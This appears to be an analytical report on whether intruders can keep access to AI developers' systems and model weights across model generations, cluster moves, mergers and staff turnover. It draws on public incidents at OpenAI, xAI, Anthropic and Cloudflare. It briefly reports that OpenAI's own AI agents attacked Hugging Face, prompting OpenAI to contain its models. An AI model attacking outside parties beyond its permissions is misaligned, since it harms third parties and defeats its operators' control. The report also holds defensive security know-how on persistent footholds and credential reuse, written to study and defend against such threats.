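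OpenAI's move from Microsoft to Oracle for its main training runs looks like such a change. It trained GPT-4 on Microsoft's machines and GPT-5.5 at a site that runs on Oracle's cloud with newer Nvidia hardware. But OpenAI also kept Microsoft as a provider. It says it works with a range of cloud providers and data center companies because no single one can build enough capacity, and it reported in April 2026 that it had secured more than 3 gigawatts in 90 days.

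Adding a provider, unlike replacing one, increases the chance that an intruder gets in somewhere. Suppose an intruder has a 10 percent chance of getting in through any one provider during a model generation, and that the chances are independent. With three providers, his chance of getting in through at least one is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27 percent. This assumes that all three hold weights he wants. If the developer kept its best model with one provider and gave the others less sensitive work, the extra providers would add much less risk.

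Some of these arrangements will also outlast many models. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power under a contract that runs through May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. An intruder inside SpaceX's systems could therefore expect Anthropic to remain a customer for about three years. SpaceX also develops the competing Grok models, so Anthropic has to protect its weights on a rival's premises.

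### Staff who leave and staff who arrive

Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that by March 2026, nine of the 11 people who founded xAI with Musk had left, and that about a dozen senior engineers had left before the latest of those cofounders did. The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"* names Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen as the two who stayed. Musk brought in "problem solvers" from SpaceX and Tesla and hired two senior people from Cursor, which makes AI coding tools.

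When an employee leaves and the company closes her accounts, an intruder can no longer use the password he stole from her or the malware on her work laptop. If she was working for him, he also loses his insider. He keeps any footholds in service accounts or her colleagues' accounts. A foreign intelligence service may find it easier to approach her for what she knows once she has left.

New employees can give an attacker back the access it lost. Suppose again, as in Nevo's example, that a company has 50 employees, each with a 98 percent chance of being trustworthy. Suppose also that exactly one of them is a spy, and that the company replaces a randomly chosen half of the 50 before its next model. The spy has a 50 percent chance of staying, and the chance that at least one of the 25 newcomers is a spy is 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40 percent. The chance that the next group contains a spy is therefore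 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or about 70 percent.

Without turnover, the chance would have been 100 percent. But if none of the original 50 was a spy, turnover raises the chance from zero to 40 percent. In the earlier formula, replacing half the staff lowers *q* from 1 to 0.7 and raises *r* from 0 to 0.4. This helps the developer only if it already had a spy, which it is unlikely to know.

The calculation assumes that newcomers are no riskier than the people they replace, which may understate the risk when a company hires in a hurry. Musk said that he and a colleague were going back through rejected applications to find promising candidates. Meta reportedly hired at least 14 researchers from competitors by the end of June 2025, mostly from OpenAI. Experienced researchers have a work history that an employer can check, but a company competing for them has a reason not to spend months checking it.

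### How a move can let an intruder in

SpaceX brought the first cluster of Colossus 1 online in 122 days and that of Colossus 2 in 91. It says a typical new 100-megawatt data center takes about two years, although Colossus 1 had a head start because it reused a factory building. Meta also said its rebuild moved faster than any of its earlier development cycles, according to Social Media Today. Moving quickly gives an intruder less time to follow the developer to the new systems, but it also gives security staff less time to check new machines, close temporary accounts and examine suppliers. This doesn't establish that either company's new systems were less secure than its old ones.

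Mergers create new connections between companies. In 2026, xAI became part of SpaceX, and the combined company then acquired Cursor. Its first model after the purchase was Grok 4.5, which it trained alongside Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic as users of the same site. Engineers who build a model together need some access to each other's code, data or machines. An intruder already inside Cursor when it was acquired might have gained a route to Grok without breaking into xAI. SpaceX warns investors that it relies increasingly on interconnected systems and outside vendors, whose security it does not control, but companies routinely include such warnings in filings, so this one does not indicate a particular weakness.

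Changes in how developers train models also bring in more outsiders. Reinforcement learning requires many tasks and software environments in which the model can attempt them, and developers buy many of these from specialist companies. One of them, Mercor, logged about 2.5 million hours of expert work in the second quarter of 2026, which Kan and colleagues equate to about 4,800 full-time workers. Meta has assigned about 3,000 of its own engineers to similar work. If a developer runs a supplier's environment on its new cluster without checking it, the environment can bring in malicious code.

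Meta has also started to record employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements to help create training tasks. It has since strengthened the privacy protections and lets employees pause the recording for 30 minutes. An intruder who reached these recordings could see how staff approve requests and which systems they open, and might even find passwords if Meta does not filter them out. The intruder would learn more from them about how to get back in after a move than from most stolen documents.

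The formula for *p*, the share of generations an intruder reaches in the long run, can show whether these new openings outweigh the footholds a move removes. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an intruder's footholds have a 90 percent chance of surviving if the developer stays where it is and a 20 percent chance if it moves, and that an intruder without a foothold has a 10 percent chance of breaking in before the next model. Counting the chance that an intruder who loses every foothold gets back in before the next model, the intruder reaches 53 percent of generations if the developer always stays and 12 percent if it always moves. If haste and new suppliers raise the chance of breaking in to 30 percent for a developer that always moves, the intruder reaches 35 percent of its generations, and moving loses more than half of its benefit. Moving stops helping once that chance reaches about 47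 percent.

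## What stays in place from one model to the next

Developers have a reason to keep many of their systems when they move to a new cluster, because their engineers want to start work there at once with the logins, code and messages they already have. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough about their internal systems to give a rough picture of what they keep.

### OpenAI's research systems in 2024

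The fullest account is OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), which describes the company's setup as of June that year. OpenAI ran its research on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and used Microsoft's Entra ID as its identity provider. Entra ID could detect unusual logins and require extra checks when a sign-in looked risky. Kubernetes, a program that assigns jobs to machines, also limited what each user and each job could do. Researchers who needed further rights had to get them through AccessManager, a service OpenAI had written.

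OpenAI researchers who wanted to read the weights of an unreleased model searched AccessManager for the storage that held them, and GPT-4 suggested a specific role with access. More than one person had to approve each request, and the permission ended after a set period unless the researcher renewed it. OpenAI's engineers configured the machines through code, and more than one person also had to approve each change before it went live.

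Access systems are mostly not tied to a particular cluster, so a developer that keeps them for a new cluster also keeps an intruder's account and the controls on it. For example, OpenAI could open another site on Azure, connect it to the same Entra ID and AccessManager, and configure it from the same code. An intruder with an engineer's account might then be able to log in to the new site, but he would need the same approvals as on the old one.

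### Sign-on and access requests

OpenAI was still using AccessManager in 2026. Its job advertisement *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, online that year, lists duties that include expanding the service and planning a single platform to govern access for people, AI agents, programs and clouds. AccessManager has therefore stayed in use through the releases of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 and the opening of the Abilene data center.

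OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Identity Infrastructure Engineering*, another job advertisement from the same team, describes the work as protecting model weights and other critical systems "across multiple cloud environments". It calls for consistent access rules across Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds and any others OpenAI may use in future.

Anthropic is building something similar. Its identity team is working on "a single control plane" for staff access to clouds and applications, according to Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, a guide for job applicants hosted outside the company's website. Anthropic's *Engineering Manager, Access Management* also describes a central service for access requests, linked to personnel records. Anthropic's security engineers decide how people and programs prove who they are on the training infrastructure.

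Recruitment pages describe both what a team runs and what it hopes to build, so they are weak evidence about finished systems. They are better evidence of intent, and both companies clearly want one set of access rules for all their clusters. This helps security because the developer can close a departing employee's account everywhere at once, but it also means a new cluster will probably accept existing accounts.

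How much an intruder gains depends on what he controls. An ordinary employee's account gets him into the new cluster only if that employee has rights there. An administrator's account in the identity provider is far more dangerous because it could let him create accounts or take over existing ones on every system that relies on the provider. If he controlled the access-request service, he might be able to grant himself rights without anyone's approval. Linking accounts to personnel records makes an invented employee easier to spot, but it doesn't expose an intruder who uses a real employee's account.

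Both companies also have to manage access for AI agents, some of which work on research tasks for hours without supervision. OpenAI wants to limit each agent's permissions by time and action, and to stop agents from sharing credentials. A developer will want its agents to have access to a new cluster as soon as its engineers do. An intruder who used an agent's account might be harder to notice, because an agent may work at any hour and use many systems.

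### Code, build systems and stored secrets

An intruder with access to a developer's code may be able to follow a rewrite as it happens. If he can also change the code, he may get his own instructions onto the new machines.

*Reflections on OpenAI*, an essay a former engineer posted in July 2025, gives some idea of how much code a rewrite leaves unchanged. OpenAI kept its code in one giant repository, mostly in Python, and he came across about half a dozen separate libraries for tasks such as managing queues. He worked on products, so the code for training frontier models may have been elsewhere. But if it was in the same repository, OpenAI could have rewritten all the training code without changing most of the other code or anyone's access.

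The build and deployment pipeline turns code into running software. It needs broad permissions on each new cluster, so an intruder who controls the pipeline could run their own program on the new machines from the first day. OpenAI restricted who could create or start its infrastructure pipelines because they can read stored secrets. Anthropic uses GitHub Actions and CircleCI, two commercial services that don't depend on any particular cluster. Its engineers also sign finished programs so that a machine can check where they came from, but a signature doesn't protect against an intruder who controls the system that builds and signs the program.

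Stored secrets, the passwords and keys that programs use, can carry over from one cluster to the next. If a training job on the new cluster needs data from the old storage, the quickest solution is to copy the old job's key across. An intruder who has already stolen that key can still use it, including on any new storage that accepts it. OpenAI kept its secrets in a dedicated service that only authorized people and jobs could read. This makes keys harder to steal, but a stolen copy will keep working until the developer replaces the key.

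### Laptops, messages and outside companies

Engineers have no reason to change laptops when they start using another cluster. Anthropic's May 2025 report on ASL-3, a stricter security standard the company had just adopted, lists employees' devices as one of six routes of attack. An intruder who controls an engineer's laptop can act through it while she is signed in, whichever cluster she is using. Anthropic lets only approved programs run on its devices and says this blocks less sophisticated malware.

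The IT department is another link between old and new systems. Anthropic's *IT Systems Engineer* describes a team that needs expertise in laptops, identity systems and cloud infrastructure. If one administrator has rights over all three, an intruder with that person's account could reach a new cluster in several ways.

Chat and documents give an intruder information and a way to deceive people. The former OpenAI engineer received only about ten emails in more than a year at the company, because it did nearly everything on Slack, a workplace chat service. An intruder who could read those messages might learn where the next cluster was, who was setting it up and who approved requests. They could also write to an approver from a colleague's account. OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in that year, so many approvers would not have known the account's owner personally.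 But the company divided Slack into several workspaces with different permissions, which limits how much an intruder can read from one account.

Outside companies with long contracts may also keep their access from one model to the next. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have controls equivalent to its own, including multi-person code review and audit logs. A breach at a supplier does not necessarily expose the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions contractors at data-labeling firms who obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, but nobody took any weights.

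A developer can also make access decisions itself instead of leaving them to a partner. OpenAI says it will directly approve sensitive access in OpenAI for Countries, its program for building AI infrastructure with other governments. A dishonest local operator then can't simply add an account, but an intruder among OpenAI's own approvers could help an attacker at every site.

### One imagined move

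Suppose a developer rents a new cluster from a cloud company it has never used before. The cloud company creates an owner account, which controls everything the developer will run there. The account is new, but the cloud company probably identifies the engineer who will hold it by her existing work email address. She opens the company's message on her usual laptop and chooses a password. If an intruder already controls the laptop, he may get the most powerful account on the new cluster before the cluster has any software. The developer could reduce this risk by giving her a new laptop and a new security key for the task.

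Next, the engineer connects the new cloud to the developer's identity provider so that her colleagues can sign in. The new cloud now accepts the old accounts, so it inherits trust from the old environment. She still has to decide what each account may do. If she copies the old groups, every administrator of the old cluster becomes an administrator of the new one, including any account an intruder has added to the group. If everyone has to apply again, the developer grants these rights anew, and someone has to look at each name.

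The engineers then run their existing configuration code through the existing pipeline. The pipeline gets a new account on the new cloud, but the developer is still trusting the same pipeline to set up the cluster. The machines also need software images, which are packaged copies of an operating system and the programs on it. If the engineers copy last year's images, they also copy any malware in them. They can instead build new images on a freshly installed machine, but they would still be trusting the same source code and outside libraries.

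Training jobs in a new cluster have to fetch data, much of which is still in the old cloud. If they use a copied key, they inherit the trust already placed in that key. Alternatively, a job can prove where it is running and receive a short-lived credential, so nobody has to store a password. Microsoft describes four steps for setting this up on Kubernetes: an administrator turns on the feature for the cluster, creates an identity, registers the cluster's jobs as allowed to use that identity, and enables the feature for the specific job.

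OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Microsoft Azure*, a similar guide for customers, shows a sample Microsoft credential that expires after an hour. The rule that lets the program obtain another one stays in place until an administrator changes it. A thief who copies the credential can use it for at most an hour, but an intruder who controls the program can keep obtaining new ones. A new cluster needs a new rule, but the administrator who writes it signs in through the old identity provider.

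Once training starts, the cluster saves checkpoints and the developer decides who may read them. If the developer follows OpenAI's 2024 rules, each reader needs approval from more than one person, and the approval expires. The developer can grant this access afresh even if it has inherited trust at every earlier step. However, the approvers still use their old accounts, and an administrator with full control of the storage may be able to read the checkpoints without approval.

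### Why a surviving account may not reach the weights

The main argument against the view that a foothold carries over from one model to the next is that access to the weights is controlled. An intruder may keep a working login for years and still never gain access to a model's weights.

According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI protects its employees and infrastructure with YubiKeys, small devices used to sign in. Anthropic requires a physical security key from any employee who needs access to the weights. An intruder who has only a password can't sign in to a system that requires such a key, whether on the old cluster or the new one. He would have to take over a session an employee had already opened, and Anthropic also makes sessions time out.

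Access to the old network may not help an attacker much either. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* mentions "zero-trust" designs, in which a system checks each request even if it comes from a machine inside the company. Under such a design, an intruder on an old server would still need an account with the right permissions on the new cluster.

Expiring permissions are particularly useful during a move. Suppose they last 30 days and the developer takes four months to bring the new cluster into use. A forgotten account will have lost its rights by then, because nobody renewed them. An engineer who still works with the weights will have renewed hers, so an intruder in her account keeps his access, but he now depends on an active employee who may notice him. Narrow roles limit him further, since an engineer who moves to product work should lose permission to read the weights.

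An intruder who gets past these controls may still need somebody's approval. At Anthropic, an employee has to give a reason for needing the weights, and a second person has to approve the request at that moment. The intruder's chance of success depends heavily on whether approvers report strange requests or just refuse them. Suppose they accept 10 percent of his requests, refuse 60 percent without telling anyone and report 30 percent to the security team. If he keeps asking until somebody accepts or reports a request, he succeeds with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25 percent. If approvers still accepted 10 percent but reported only 5 percent, his chance would rise to 67 percent.

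This control is much weaker if the intruder has taken over the laptop of an engineer who regularly works with the weights. The intruder can wait for a colleague to approve the engineer's request, then act while the engineer's permission lasts.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a developer stops any unexplained traffic above 20 gigabytes a day, an intruder would need 100 days to copy out a 2-terabyte model, about as long as the interval between some recent models. The limit works whichever account the intruder uses. In May 2025, Anthropic called its controls preliminary but expected them eventually to make theft very difficult, even for an intruder who had compromised much of its network. However, a developer has to set up such limits separately on each new cluster, and legitimate transfers during the move to a new cluster can be large enough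 to hide a theft.

In the previous section's made-up example, an intruder whose footholds had a 90 percent chance of surviving had access in 53 percent of generations if the developer never moved to a new cluster. Suppose these controls limit him to an ordinary account, from which he can reach the weights in one out of five of those generations. He then reaches the weights of about 11 percent of all generations (0.53 × 0.2). Moving to a new cluster every time, without these controls, gave nearly the same result, 12 percent. A developer that did both would lose the weights of about 2 percent of generations.

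A lasting account gives the intruder repeated chances to reach the weights. If he kept it for five generations and had a one-in-five chance in each, he would have a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts were independent. They probably aren't, because an account with no route to the weights in one generation may have none in the next, while a gap the developer hasn't noticed could work every time.

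### How well developers apply these controls

Both companies allow exceptions to their controls. In 2024 OpenAI called some of them vital for research and said that it added other safeguards when it made them. A year later, Anthropic listed "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among the things it still had to reduce. In their 2026 job advertisements, OpenAI wanted to replace broad standing privilege, meaning extensive rights that people hold all the time, and Anthropic wanted to find and remove unnecessary access. These passages show that the controls had gaps, but not that either company is unusually careless, because job advertisements dwell on problems for the new employee to solve.

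OpenAI changed its research systems considerably in the summer of 2026, after its own AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. It stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools on research clusters, then decided case by case which work could resume. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reports that OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges. OpenAI did this mainly to contain its models, and it doesn't mention replacing its identity provider or its employees' accounts. The changes should still leave a human intruder with fewer routes between systems. They also imply that such services and privileges were still in place two years after OpenAI published its 2024 description.

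The controls may also be too weak against the attackers most likely to keep their access through a move to a new cluster or codebase. Anthropic aimed its more than 100 ASL-3 controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. It excluded from their scope states that specifically target the company and employees who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. An intruder who takes over such an employee's account has much the same opportunities as the employee.

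Outsiders can't check most of this. OpenAI withholds the details of how it detects intruders, and it hired a security firm to test its research environment but gave no results. Anthropic removes sensitive passages from its public plans. Both have good reason, because the details would help an attacker. But outsiders can't estimate an intruder's chance of keeping access through a move without knowing how many exceptions exist, whether permissions for service accounts expire as employees' do, and how many stored secrets the developer replaces. The companies' public descriptions don't include this information. They also reveal little about other developers, such as Google and Meta, which have run their own data centers and internal networks for many years and may organize access quite differently.

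Anthropic is preparing for a more thorough separation. In the October 19, 2026 version of its safety roadmap, it reports that it has built prototype environments to test how its main work would run under extreme security, and has begun to put the necessary controls into use. It plans to run some finished models in isolated environments soon. As it builds its own data centers, it has also set new goals for physical security and for securing the machines. It hopes to complete most of this wider program by July 2027. But in May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, and at the current pace of releases it will probably train several more model generations in that time.

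## Security incidents at AI developers

Developers describe the controls that protect their model weights but seldom report how often outsiders get past them. Seven incidents at OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic that became public by October 2026 give some idea of which systems outsiders can reach.

| Incident | What outsiders could do | For how long | Long-lived system involved | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
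| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Read staff discussions of model design | Unknown | Internal forum | Not reached |
| xAI, first leaked key, 2025 | Query at least 60 models | About two months | Accounts on the model service | Queries only |
| xAI, second leaked key, 2025 | Query at least 52 models | Unknown | Accounts on the model service | Queries only |
| OpenAI, Axios attack, March 2026 | Run code in a job that signs Mac apps | Unknown | Build pipeline | No sign of access |
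| OpenAI, TanStack attack, May 2026 | Take credentials from some code repositories | About two days at most | Employee devices, code hosting | No sign of access |
| OpenAI, Hacktron test, July 2026 | Use employees' accounts and propose code changes | Less than a day | Sign-on system, code hosting | Not reached |
| Anthropic, Cathedral test, October 2026 | Read salaries, meeting transcripts and Slack messages | Unclear | Business software, chat | Not reached |

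A developer would normally keep every system in the fourth column when it moves to a new training cluster.

### Two leaked keys at xAI

The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that in early 2025 an xAI employee left an API key, the password a program sends with each request to a model, in a public GitHub repository. The key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models, including what looked like an unreleased version of Grok 2.5. Some of the models appeared to have been trained on SpaceX and Tesla data.

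GitGuardian, a company that scans GitHub for exposed secrets, found the key on March 2 and sent the employee an automatic email. The email was one of hundreds, and nobody at GitGuardian followed up. On April 30, after an independent researcher had found the same key, GitGuardian wrote to xAI directly. xAI replied 12 hours later, asking GitGuardian to use xAI's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. The key stopped working a few hours after that, less than a day after GitGuardian contacted xAI but 59 days after it first emailed the employee.

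In July 2025 a software developer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the US government's cost-cutting office, published another xAI key on GitHub. The key gave access to at least 52 models, including the newest, Grok 4, according to Tom's Guide's *A leaked xAI security key could put your data at risk*. It reportedly still worked when that article appeared.

Anyone who used these keys was querying models on xAI's machines, and xAI could end that access by revoking the key, but it could not revoke a stolen copy of the weights. Queries can still help somebody imitate a model. OpenAI has accused people at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of using them to extract its models' hidden reasoning, though it said they had not broken into its databases, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*.

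A new training cluster would probably not have disabled either key, because both belonged to accounts on the service that answers queries, and a developer adds new models to that service as it finishes them. Suppose a developer releases a model every 91 days, roughly the gap between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, and a leaked key works for 59 days. If the key leaks at a random time, the chance that a new model comes out while the key still works is 59/91, or about 65 percent. If the developer revokes the key within 14 hours, the chance is below 1 percent.

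Someone watching GitHub for leaked xAI keys could have queried an unreleased Grok 2.5 in the spring and Grok 4 in July. That access would have covered more than one model generation, but through re-entry, because a different person leaked the second key in a separate mistake. There is no public evidence that anyone hostile used either key.

### Infected software at OpenAI

On March 31, 2026, attackers released a malicious version of Axios, a free software library that programs use to exchange data over the web. An automated job at OpenAI downloaded and ran that version, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). The job helped sign the company's Mac apps, so it had access to the certificate that proves an app comes from OpenAI.

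OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, partly because of the order in which the job's steps ran, but replaced it anyway. It traced the problem to two settings. The job accepted whatever version of a component carried a certain label, when it should have named an exact version. The job also had no minimum waiting time before using newly published packages. Even a few days' delay gives others a chance to notice that a package is malicious.

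In a similar attack six weeks later, on May 11, a group called TeamPCP published 84 malicious files across 42 packages of TanStack, a set of tools for building web applications (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*). The malware infected two OpenAI employees' devices and used their access to reach some of the company's internal code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) confirms that the attackers took "limited credential material" from these repositories. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached production systems or intellectual property, or that anyone had misused the stolen credentials.

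OpenAI also confirmed in its post that the two devices lacked protections it had been introducing in phases since the Axios attack. The new settings would have blocked the download. Between the two attacks, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a new base model. Whatever it rebuilt for that model, it was updating the security of employees' devices on a separate schedule.

After the TanStack attack, OpenAI isolated the affected devices and accounts, ended open sessions and replaced every credential in the affected repositories. This was a reset in the FlipIt sense, but it covered only what the investigators believed the malware had touched. SecurityWeek reported that the attackers had also taken secrets from the two devices, which OpenAI's post does not mention. If they did, the clean-up had to cover those secrets too to be complete.

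The TanStack malware searched for credentials in more than 100 places and installed itself in programming tools such as VS Code, where it could remain after the initial attack, according to *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* (Paganini, 2026). An engineer who kept using the same laptop could then carry the malware from one project to the next. OpenAI has not said whether this happened on its two affected devices, and it probably mattered little there because the company responded quickly. The malware's design shows that attackers can try to persist on equipment that a new cluster does not replace.

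Replacing a credential can take time even when a company knows about the problem. OpenAI did not fully revoke its old Mac certificate until 38 days after the Axios attack, and following the TanStack attack it planned to revoke the certificate 30 days after its announcement. Immediate revocation might have stopped customers from installing OpenAI's apps. Meanwhile, OpenAI worked with Apple to keep new software from being approved under the old certificate, so the remaining risk was small. A developer faces a similar choice with an old service account that several training jobs depend on, and if hurried may well postpone replacing it until after the move.

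The Axios attack is the only one of the seven incidents publicly linked to a state. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* says that experts attribute it to North Korean hackers. However, developers download Axios more than 100 million times a week, and OpenAI was one of many victims, so the case is weak evidence of what an intelligence service could do if it spent years on one AI developer.

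### Researchers who broke in

In *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob of the security company Hacktron AI describe how they took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts on July 25, 2026. They started from OpenAI's public help forum, which ran on another company's software, and reached the accounts through a flaw in OpenAI's sign-on system. One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to the company's code. The researchers used Codex to propose a harmless change in OpenAI's main internal repository, and say they avoided learning anything sensitive.

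They needed less than 72 hours from their first finding, and OpenAI fixed its side about 14 hours after their first report. Rao (2026) notes in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that the work was part of a bug-hunting program, although OpenAI said its program excluded attacks on the forum itself. How long the flaw had existed before July 25 is not public, and a hostile intruder who found it earlier would have had no reason to report it.

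This incident comes closest to showing how a foothold might reach a new cluster, because it involved both the sign-on system and the code repository. Under OpenAI's 2024 rules for its research machines, however, an intruder would have had to deceive more than one reviewer to get a proposed change run, or else find something useful in the code he could read. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* says the hijacked account also gave access to Slack and email, whereas rootxharsh and colleagues claim only that they could potentially have reached other connected services.

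The researchers' pull request was number 1,186,742 in OpenAI's repository. GitHub numbers each repository's pull requests and issues in a single sequence, so the high number is a small piece of evidence that a codebase can outlast a model generation. OpenAI had probably used this repository through several model releases, although coding agents can now create pull requests and issues quickly.

In October, Cathedral, a security company founded that year by former DOGE staff, got into some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems through flaws in business software from outside suppliers. It reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026), which drew on a Washington Post report. Anthropic confirmed the access but said Cathedral had not reached its code, model weights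 or customers' conversations with Claude.

The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral says its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic says the researchers first spent several days attacking its own software and only then turned to its suppliers' tools. If Anthropic is right, that is modest evidence that its own software was the harder target. Anthropic also says that its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and of not disclosing everything it did inside. Both companies have a reason to favor their own account, since Cathedral sells security services and Anthropic was about to go public.

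Anthropic disconnected the affected services until their suppliers confirmed that the flaws were fixed, and found no sign that anyone else had used them. A hostile intruder could still have kept what he learned from the messages, such as which people to approach next. A senior US official who spoke anonymously thought Chinese organizations would have little trouble doing what Cathedral did. This is plausible, but he offered no evidence that they had done it.

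The Hacktron and Cathedral tests don't establish how well AI developers' model weights would withstand a persistent attacker. The Hacktron researchers chose to stop once they had proved their point, and Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Infobae nevertheless concludes that developers guard their models closely and that these protections stopped recent intruders.

Infobae also mentions an OpenAI engineer whom the FBI arrested in October and accused of hiding a recorder in a television in the executive meeting room. The accusation is unconfirmed and involves an insider rather than outside attackers. If it is true, the recorder would have kept working regardless of which cluster OpenAI was using.

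### How much the absence of a longer case counts for

No intruder is publicly known to have kept access from one training run to the next. This is reassuring only if such a case would have become public, and the oldest of the seven incidents suggests it might not have.

In 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work and took details of how the company designed its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. The public learned of the breach 15 months later, when anonymous sources spoke to The New York Times. The company had kept quiet because the hacker took no information about customers or partners, according to Jackson (2024) in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen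 in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*. It didn't tell the police because the executives did not believe the hacker was working for a foreign government. OpenAI says it found and fixed the underlying problem, but how long the hacker had access is unknown.

The later incidents became public for reasons that would not apply to a quiet foothold in a training network. OpenAI had to explain the Axios and TanStack attacks because Mac users needed to update their apps. The Hacktron researchers wanted credit, and xAI's keys were publicly visible on GitHub. A developer might never find a spy's account on its training cluster. If it did, it could close the account without asking customers to do anything, and might keep quiet to avoid alerting the spy's employer.

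The lack of public reports may be only weak evidence that no intruder has kept access across two training runs. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that someone initially sees a 30 percent chance that at least one intruder has. If such a case had an 80 percent chance of becoming public, the lack of reports should lower the estimate to about 8 percent (0.06/0.76). If it had only a 10 percent chance, the estimate should barely move, to about 28 percent (0.27/0.97). RAND's national security experts, who knew of many undisclosed state attacks, would presumably put the chance of a case becoming public closer to 10 percent than to 80 percent.

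The short durations in the table are misleading for a similar reason. An incident gets an end date only when somebody discovers it, so the record omits access that nobody has noticed. Researchers who report their own break-ins also keep them short on purpose. These cases therefore can't supply a value for *q*, the chance that access survives to the next generation. In every case where the ending is known, somebody noticed the problem and the developer responded. No developer has credited a move to a new cluster with removing an intruder.

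The incidents provide more evidence about re-entry. Outsiders got some kind of access to OpenAI's corporate systems three times between March 31 and July 25, 2026. They were different people using different weaknesses, and one group consisted of researchers who were free to attack whatever they found, so a particular attacker could not count on an opening at the right moment. Still, an intruder who lost access to the corporate systems might reasonably expect another chance before the next new base model. The chance of re-entry, *r*, may therefore be high enough for those systems that a surviving foothold adds little, but it could be far lower for the weights.

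## Intrusions elsewhere that met a rebuild, a merger or a new data center

Five companies outside the AI industry had intruders or destructive malware in their systems around the time they rebuilt machines, took over another company or prepared a new data center.

### Cloudflare's four overlooked credentials

Cloudflare runs a global network that speeds up and protects other companies' websites. Its employees signed on through Okta, a commercial identity provider. Intruders had access to Okta's customer support system from October 2 to 17, 2023, and reached files connected with 134 customers, according to The Record's *Nation-state actor used stolen Okta credentials in Thanksgiving attack, Cloudflare says*. The breach exposed thousands of Cloudflare's credentials.

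Cloudflare meant to replace all of the credentials but missed four because it wrongly believed they were unused, according to *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by three of its executives, Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas. One was a token for remote access to the company's Atlassian software, which held its wiki, work tickets and source code. The other three were service accounts. One could administer the ticket system, another could read the source code, and the third could access a separate cloud environment that held nothing sensitive.

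The intruders began trying these credentials on November 14, about four weeks after the Okta breach. They could not get into Cloudflare's sign-on system or customer dashboard, but a day later they were reading the wiki and the tickets. On November 16 they created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's and added it to several groups, so that they would still have access if Cloudflare closed the service account they had used to get in.

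The attackers opened only 202 of 194,100 wiki pages and 36 of about two million tickets, which they chose carefully. They searched for words such as "secret" and "token", and read tickets about replacing secrets, getting around multi-factor sign-in, and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach, so they could study the clean-up that had missed them. They also viewed 120 of 11,904 code repositories and packed 76 for download. Nearly all of the 76 dealt with backups, network management, identity, remote access or the tools that configure machines.

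On November 22 the intruders installed a remote-control program on the Atlassian server and used it to try to reach other systems. One was a console server (a machine for managing other machines) with access to a data center in São Paulo that Cloudflare had not yet put into production. The intruders could try to reach it because Cloudflare had not enforced one of its access rules, but they did not get in.

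The next day they added the service account to an administrator group, which set off an automatic alert within two minutes. Cloudflare closed the account 35 minutes after the alert and the fake employee's account 48 minutes later. The intruders' last known activity was on the morning of November 24, ten days after their first attempt.

Cloudflare then worked until January 5 to keep the intruders from using what they had read to get back in. It replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems, and reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network. It also returned the São Paulo equipment to the manufacturers and replaced it, even though their specialists found no sign of tampering. The security firm CrowdStrike investigated separately and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

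Of these cases, Cloudflare's São Paulo data center is the closest parallel to a new training cluster. The intruders, who Cloudflare believes were working for a state, tried to get into the data center before it opened and failed. They could already send requests to it from a server in the old environment, so being new was not enough to protect it. Prince and colleagues do not say which control blocked them, but they credit access rules, firewalls and physical security keys with containing the intrusion as a whole.

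Cloudflare's four overlooked credentials also show how hard it is to replace every credential. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a developer has 5,000 credentials and a one-in-1,000 chance of overlooking each. The chance of overlooking none is 0.999^5000, or less than 1 percent. To raise that chance to 90 percent, the developer would have to cut its error rate to about one in 50,000. An overlooked credential helps an intruder only if he has a copy, but Cloudflare's four were among those it knew had leaked.

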